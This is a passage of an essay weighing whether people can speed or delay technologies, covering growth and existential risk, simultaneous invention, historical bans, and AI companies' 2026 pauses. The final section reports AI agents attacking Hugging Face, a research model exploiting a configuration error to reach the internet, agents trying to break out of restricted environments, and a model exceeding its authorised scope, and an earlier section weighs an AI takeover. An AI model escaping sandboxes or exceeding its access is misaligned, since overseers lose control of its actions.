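The protections have to speed up along with everything else. In another of their examples, safety improves independently of technological growth, and faster growth lowers the chance of survival to zero. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the development of ways to engineer viruses may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. Like Ord's, their argument is about uniform acceleration, so it doesn't show that any particular dangerous technology should come sooner.

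It also matters whether danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. A commenter on an earlier draft, in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, imagined growth stopping for a thousand years and expected the risk to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now discuss this kind of risk, using the economist Chad Jones's comparison with Russian roulette. If every invention is one pull of the trigger, inventing faster means the same number of pulls in less time, so the total risk doesn't change. Stopping altogether lowers it. If running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another, going faster increases the risk, unless better policy makes up for it.

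Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of their paper, say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they add that it stays above zero as long as existing technologies carry any risk. This is a good argument against stopping growth for ever but a weaker one against slowing it, because a rate can be above zero and still well below the present one.

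Finally, the conclusion depends on someone adopting sensible policies. A commenter in the same discussion objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems' values might become fixed before people notice the risk and start spending money to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version of the model because it tied risk to consumption, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his work. He thinks the growth of technology itself probably drives the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model avoids his criticism. They concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and they insist that they aren't arguing against regulation. In their model, one of the main benefits of getting rich sooner is that people adopt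 strict regulation of dangerous technologies sooner.

*Book Review*, a post about their work, describes an argument by Trammell. If growth is more or less inevitable, and it either always raises existential risk or always lowers it, but nobody knows which, we might as well speed it up. The reasoning seems to be that if growth makes the world safer, we want that safety soon, and if growth makes it more dangerous, a catastrophe is coming anyway and faster growth can't make it more likely.

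Acceleration can bring a catastrophe sooner without making it more likely to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when a catastrophe is certain, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. In the same way, a nephew who poisons his aunt shortens her life, even though she was certain to die eventually.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

Faster progress might also protect people sooner from natural dangers. Ord finds this idea intriguing, but answers that there is little natural extinction risk to remove, while progress seems to be adding larger risks of its own. He also says this would be a new argument, since the original claim was that progress makes life better, not that it makes the future longer.

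Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Achieving complete protection a year sooner would avoid at most that much risk. In a billion-year future, avoiding it is worth up to about 1,100 years, far more than the year itself. But if human-made risk is 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 870 times as large as that natural risk. Hurrying would then cancel the benefit if it raised one year's human-made risk by only about one part in 870.

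Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural dangers out of their model and say that including them would only strengthen their results. They're right if faster progress already lowers human-made risk, but if it raises that risk noticeably, protection from asteroids is far too small a benefit to make up for it.

### If AI systems inherit the future

Barnett, one of the three Mechanize authors who think the future of AI is already written, challenges the usual case for delaying AI in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. He describes that case as a version of Bostrom's sum, in which people alive now lose medical advances while they wait, but a lower risk to all future generations supposedly outweighs this by far. He objects that a superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to fill the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would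 leave them empty.

To a total utilitarian, it doesn't matter in itself whether the future belongs to humans. If AI systems are conscious and live good lives, a galaxy full of them is as valuable as a galaxy full of equally happy people. So the utilitarian case for delay depends on the claim that a future run by AI systems would be worth less, and Barnett thinks its supporters rarely defend that claim. In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considered three moral perspectives and thought that only one, which he doesn't find compelling, clearly favours a long delay to make AI safer.

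Suppose that a future run by AI systems would be worth a fraction *r* of one that humans control. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is then worth

(1 − *r*) × 10,000,000 years.

Let *r* be the value of a future run by AI systems divided by the value of one run by humans. If *r* is 0, a utilitarian should accept a delay of 10 million years, Bostrom's original figure, to make an AI takeover one percentage point less likely. If *r* is 0.9, the acceptable delay is still a million years, and at 0.999 it is 10,000 years. So Barnett's challenge does little to weaken the case for delay if AI systems would probably make slightly worse use of the future than we would. It succeeds if *r* is 1 or more on average. At 1.1, a utilitarian should be willing to wait a million years to make a takeover one percentage point more likely.

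One commenter on Barnett's post objected that he gives no evidence for his very strong claim that the two kinds of civilisation are equally valuable. The commenter wanted wide error bars on the comparison and doubted whether AI systems would have any moral value at all. Someone replying to the earlier post argued that the kind of beings who exist may matter much more than how many there are. The respondent also thought that careful reflection might lead other humans to want things similar to what the respondent would want.

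Wide uncertainty doesn't by itself favour either side. Barnett has replied that AI systems might have better values than humans, in which case a delay could entrench the worse values. He thinks there is little evidence for either possibility, and he prefers to rely on the more concrete effects on people alive today. On that person-affecting view, he thinks the case for speed is fairly strong.

A utilitarian can't set the far future aside so easily, because so much is at stake that even a slight reason to favour earlier or later arrival matters enormously. Delay is also the easier mistake to correct. People who delay and then learn that AI systems would live wonderful lives can still create them some years later, but if AI systems take over first and turn out to feel nothing, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. This favours delay only if people use the time to find out whether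 machines can be conscious and would act on the answer.

Many opponents of a hurried launch aren't utilitarians, so relying on non-utilitarian assumptions isn't a problem for them. They can think it wrong to risk killing eight billion people without thinking that whoever came next would be unhappy.

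## How far anyone can move the date

A utilitarian who would wait a million years for a safer technology and a patient who wants a cure by Christmas both need somebody to be able to move the date. People who doubt that this is possible often point to simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. Barnett and colleagues cite both this example and the telephone. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for a telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth.

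### What simultaneous invention shows

The sociologist Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that there are thousands of cases like these. He thought a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once people have the knowledge and tools it requires and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since people had been reaching it independently for centuries. In an earlier paper he suggested that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those with only one known discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science* mentions Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

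When several inventors are close to the same invention, losing one of them delays it very little. If Hall had given up in 1885, Héroult would still have found the aluminium smelting process in 1886, so the world would have waited less than a year longer. Without Bell, Gray would have had a telephone design ready on the same day.

But these cases show only what happens when one person drops out and everything else stays the same. Neither Hall nor Héroult could have built an industry in a society without generators to supply electricity. Merton's conditions include the tools people have and the problems they attend to, and governments can influence both. A country that stops funding chemistry for thirty years loses its equivalent of Hall and most of the people who might have replaced him. If every country does the same, the technology could arrive decades later.

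Lists of simultaneous inventions also don't show how common such inventions are, because the people who compile the lists look for those cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites better evidence, including a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in which 63 per cent said they had been beaten to a result at least once. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of being beaten of about 2.5 per cent per project. A later study of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, found that separate teams had been working on the same thing in 2.9 per cent of cases.

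Suppose a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is *q* each year. The chance that nobody has published it after *n* years is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 2 to 3 per cent, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being unpublished twenty years later. Clancy thinks important ideas attract more people, and he considers a *q* of 10 per cent for them, which lowers the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12 per cent. Even then, the average wait for a second discoverer is ten years, which is a long time if the discovery saves lives. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and *q* could also rise or fall as the rest of the field moves on.

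Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, conclude that breakthroughs emerge as multiple discoveries, which is closer to Merton's view. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, which they take as a sign that the papers do the same job. Their conclusion is compatible with Clancy's low figures, because those mostly come from ordinary papers. They also found that the pattern of multiple discoveries has a long tail, which the statistical model Merton used doesn't predict, so we may learn little about any particular idea from an average rate of rediscovery. Similarly, Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins in one database received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

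Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases of parallel invention and found that the inventors were more or less interchangeable. That may be right for problems that everybody knows are important. Clancy thinks discoveries are fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them, and if one of those people gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries. Someone who wants a technology to arrive sooner may therefore achieve more by working on a neglected part of it than by joining the many people already working on a famous problem.

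### Inventions that came late

Sandberg's example of a late invention was the semaphore, which sends messages over long distances by visible signals. A chain of semaphore towers needs little more than movable arms and telescopes, but France didn't build its first line until the 1790s, almost two centuries after the telescope was invented. Anton Howes has asked why nobody invented the telegraph earlier and, according to Progress Forum, had to look outside science for the main cause.

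It is hard to say how much sooner anyone could have built these systems, because an inventor without customers may have had to wait for a government that wanted fast messages.

War and secrecy provide a better test, because they cut one group of researchers off from another. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended, so they weren't simply making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also worked partly in isolation. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a great deal of work on such problems.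 Still, the arrival of Soviet mathematics doesn't seem to have transformed the subject in America. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides may have found them.

Public funding can also change when a technology arrives. Paul Berg, a Nobel Prize winner, had dinner in 1984 with the investors who had started the biotechnology company Genentech, and asked them where they had been in the 1950s and 1960s, when scientists needed funding for the basic research. Karpf, who repeats the story, thinks private investors stay away until most of the scientific uncertainty has gone. If he is right, a government that had delayed the basic research by ten years would probably have delayed the industry by several years too, even with the same investors waiting.

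The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rewound and run again, it would turn out completely differently. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology. It might be, because people can combine existing parts in a vast number of ways, they explore these combinations haphazardly, and a design that gets ahead early, often by luck, tends to stay ahead. But the useful combinations may be few, inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution can't, and there are probably many routes to the same facts about nature.

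Clancy concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually in one form or another. Nobody can rerun history to check this, and Clancy presents it as an argument rather than a finding.

### The record of restraint

In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote of human cloning in *WIRED*: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Scottish researchers had cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton had stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and other governments had taken similar steps. Karpf, who has reviewed the magazine's coverage, notes that its February 2001 cover announced that someone would clone a human within twelve months. The president of a biotechnology company told the magazine that someone had probably done so already, because it was "too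 bloody easy". His company closed in 2003, and in 2024 Karpf could still describe human cloning as science fiction.

Cloning requires laboratories, money and a team, but Karpf thinks people expected a lone genius to break the rules. Producing Dolly took 277 attempts. A secret university project would have required a group of scientists to deceive the people who oversee research and to risk their careers. Sandberg has a simpler explanation, that hardly anyone wants a human clone. Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning was easy to hold back because it offers nobody a quick advantage.

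Still, someone who wanted human cloning in 2002 has already waited more than twenty years. Some of that wait may be due to technical difficulty rather than the bans.

In the 1990s the American government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption. It classified the technology as a munition to control exports, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a back door for the authorities. Sandberg thinks the export controls failed largely because people could easily carry code across borders and because internet trade was growing.

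States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on a battlefield. The Red Cross said states hadn't banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle since they banned exploding bullets in 1868. Sandberg reports that the ban on blinding lasers has mostly held, although developers have made lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get round the ban. He says there seems to be little interest in blinding lasers, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty achieved.

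Nuclear power is another apparent success for restraint. Barnett and colleagues accept that people nearly ended it in the United States, but say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply energy at nearly the same price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else does the same job, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Substitutes probably do make delay easier. They can also make a delay less harmful, but coal damages health and the climate in ways its price doesn't reflect.

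From a longer list of cases, Sandberg concludes that bans can work when

- a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or its use is obvious,
- few people want it, or
- one body can make the decision and enforce it.

Attempts to delay a technology tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when they badly want it, or when many regulators, developers and customers are involved. In 2006 Congress restricted online gambling by preventing American banks and card companies from processing the payments, which was much easier than watching every gambler. By contrast, after Congress stopped federal funding for most research on human embryos in 1996, private funders and individual states kept the research going.

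Sandberg adds that none of the bans was watertight. That is a serious problem if a single violation could kill everyone, but a leaky ban can still cause a long delay. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. The ban failed if judged only by whether Canadians eventually got margarine, but it gave dairy farmers 63 years of protection. It delayed sales in only one country and did not stop people elsewhere from making margarine.

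### Why a shift may not last

Changing the date of one step in a project can change the technology's arrival date by less, most obviously because other people are working on it too. Suppose one laboratory would finish on 1 March and its rival on 22 March. If the leader stops for six weeks, it will finish on 12 April, but the rival will still finish on 22 March, so the technology will arrive only three weeks later. If the rival stops instead, the technology will still arrive on 1 March.

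In a race, one developer can usually bring the date forward more easily than it can push it back. If the leader finishes six weeks early, the technology arrives six weeks early. If the rival finishes six weeks early instead, on 8 February, the technology arrives three weeks sooner than it otherwise would have. A lasting delay may require several developers to stop together.

Changing how long one step takes can also leave the date unmoved if another step takes longer. The town couldn't use its bridge without the approach road, and a vaccine is no use until a factory can make it. If the factory will take a month longer than the research, finishing the research a month early won't bring the vaccine any sooner.

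Finally, resources can pile up during a pause. Suppose a company stops a project for 60 days with 300 days of work remaining, but keeps buying equipment and planning experiments. If the remaining work then takes 270 days, the project finishes 30 days late instead of 60. Workers who know they are behind may also drop less important tasks to catch up.

A shift in a technology's arrival date usually shrinks over time, but it can also grow. For example, a company whose first product comes out six months early may use the income to release its second a year early. Clancy's point about early leads suggests that the effect could last a long time for a design that attracts investment before its competitors do.

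### What one person can expect to contribute

Someone deciding whether to work on a technology can roughly estimate the value of changing its arrival date by multiplying the number of days they would shift it, the share of that shift that would last, and the value per day.

The hypothetical vaccine prevents 400,000 deaths a year at full use, or about 1,100 a day. Suppose a biologist is considering a job on the project. If she refuses, the laboratory will hire somebody slower, and her part of the work will finish 20 days later. There is an even chance that the factory will cause a longer delay anyway, in which case those 20 days make no difference. Otherwise, the company will hurry the later stages and win back half the lost time. On average, a quarter of the shift persists, so her expected contribution is

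20 days × 0.25 × 1,100 deaths a day = 5,500 deaths prevented.

The 20 days already allow for the fact that someone else would have done her job, so she shouldn't reduce the number again for that reason. Her estimate of the persisting share could easily be wrong. If it is 1 per cent, she can expect to prevent about 220 deaths, which is still a great deal for one person. For a weapon, the same calculation gives the harm she would help to bring forward.

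Multiplying averages can mislead if large shifts are less likely to last than small ones. A manager may ignore a two-day delay but hire ten more people to make up for a two-month one. In that case, the biologist should work out how many days of each possible shift would last, then average those numbers. She may find that her contribution is zero in most cases and very large in a few, for example when she notices a mistake that would have ruined the trial.

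### Pauses in AI development in 2026

AI companies delayed some of their own work in 2026, which tested how far they could move the date. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, by OpenAI's account, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of at most eleven days.

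Reuters described a different kind of delay in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company already had the model, so only the release date moved. The release date matters most to a patient who might benefit from a discovery that customers make with the model. But a model can escape its developers' control or be stolen before release. The important date for those dangers is when the capability first exists, and postponing a release doesn't change that date.

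Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wants to move that earlier date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow down improving AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He knows the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards.

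Two months later Anthropic acted on this itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, so delaying it could affect when the capability exists as well as when customers get it. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that the delay is at least six weeks and did not follow any security incident. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

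It is uncertain how much of the six-week delay will last. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety and related work, on top of dozens who have already moved. If they stay there, this could cause a longer delay than the pause, since a company that works 5 per cent more slowly for three years loses about eight weeks. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes these steps as experiments that Anthropic has not promised to make permanent.

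Even if Anthropic never recovers the time, a rival may build the technology first. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. That is evidence that OpenAI fell behind its rivals, but not that the technology will arrive any later, since a rival could still build it just as soon.

Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of models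 might separate the start of full self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, from a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's waits would then total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

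ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies learn so much from American ones that they wouldn't simply overtake them in a slowdown, as people often claim they would. By release date, Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. The article estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. If American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The evidence for these figures is thin, but the argument doesn't need them to be exact. Even if Anthropic's six-week delay didn't slow Chinese companies at all, they would still be more than five months behind. Other American companies are the most likely to fill a six-week gap.

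Amodei therefore wants legislation that binds all the leading developers. AI looks like a mixed case on Sandberg's conditions. The largest models need enormous data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, and only a few companies can train them. But governments and businesses badly want the technology, and no single authority covers both the United States and China. Once a company has trained a model, stealing a copy is also far easier than building a data centre. A law would therefore be more likely to delay the training of the most capable models than to control them once they exist.
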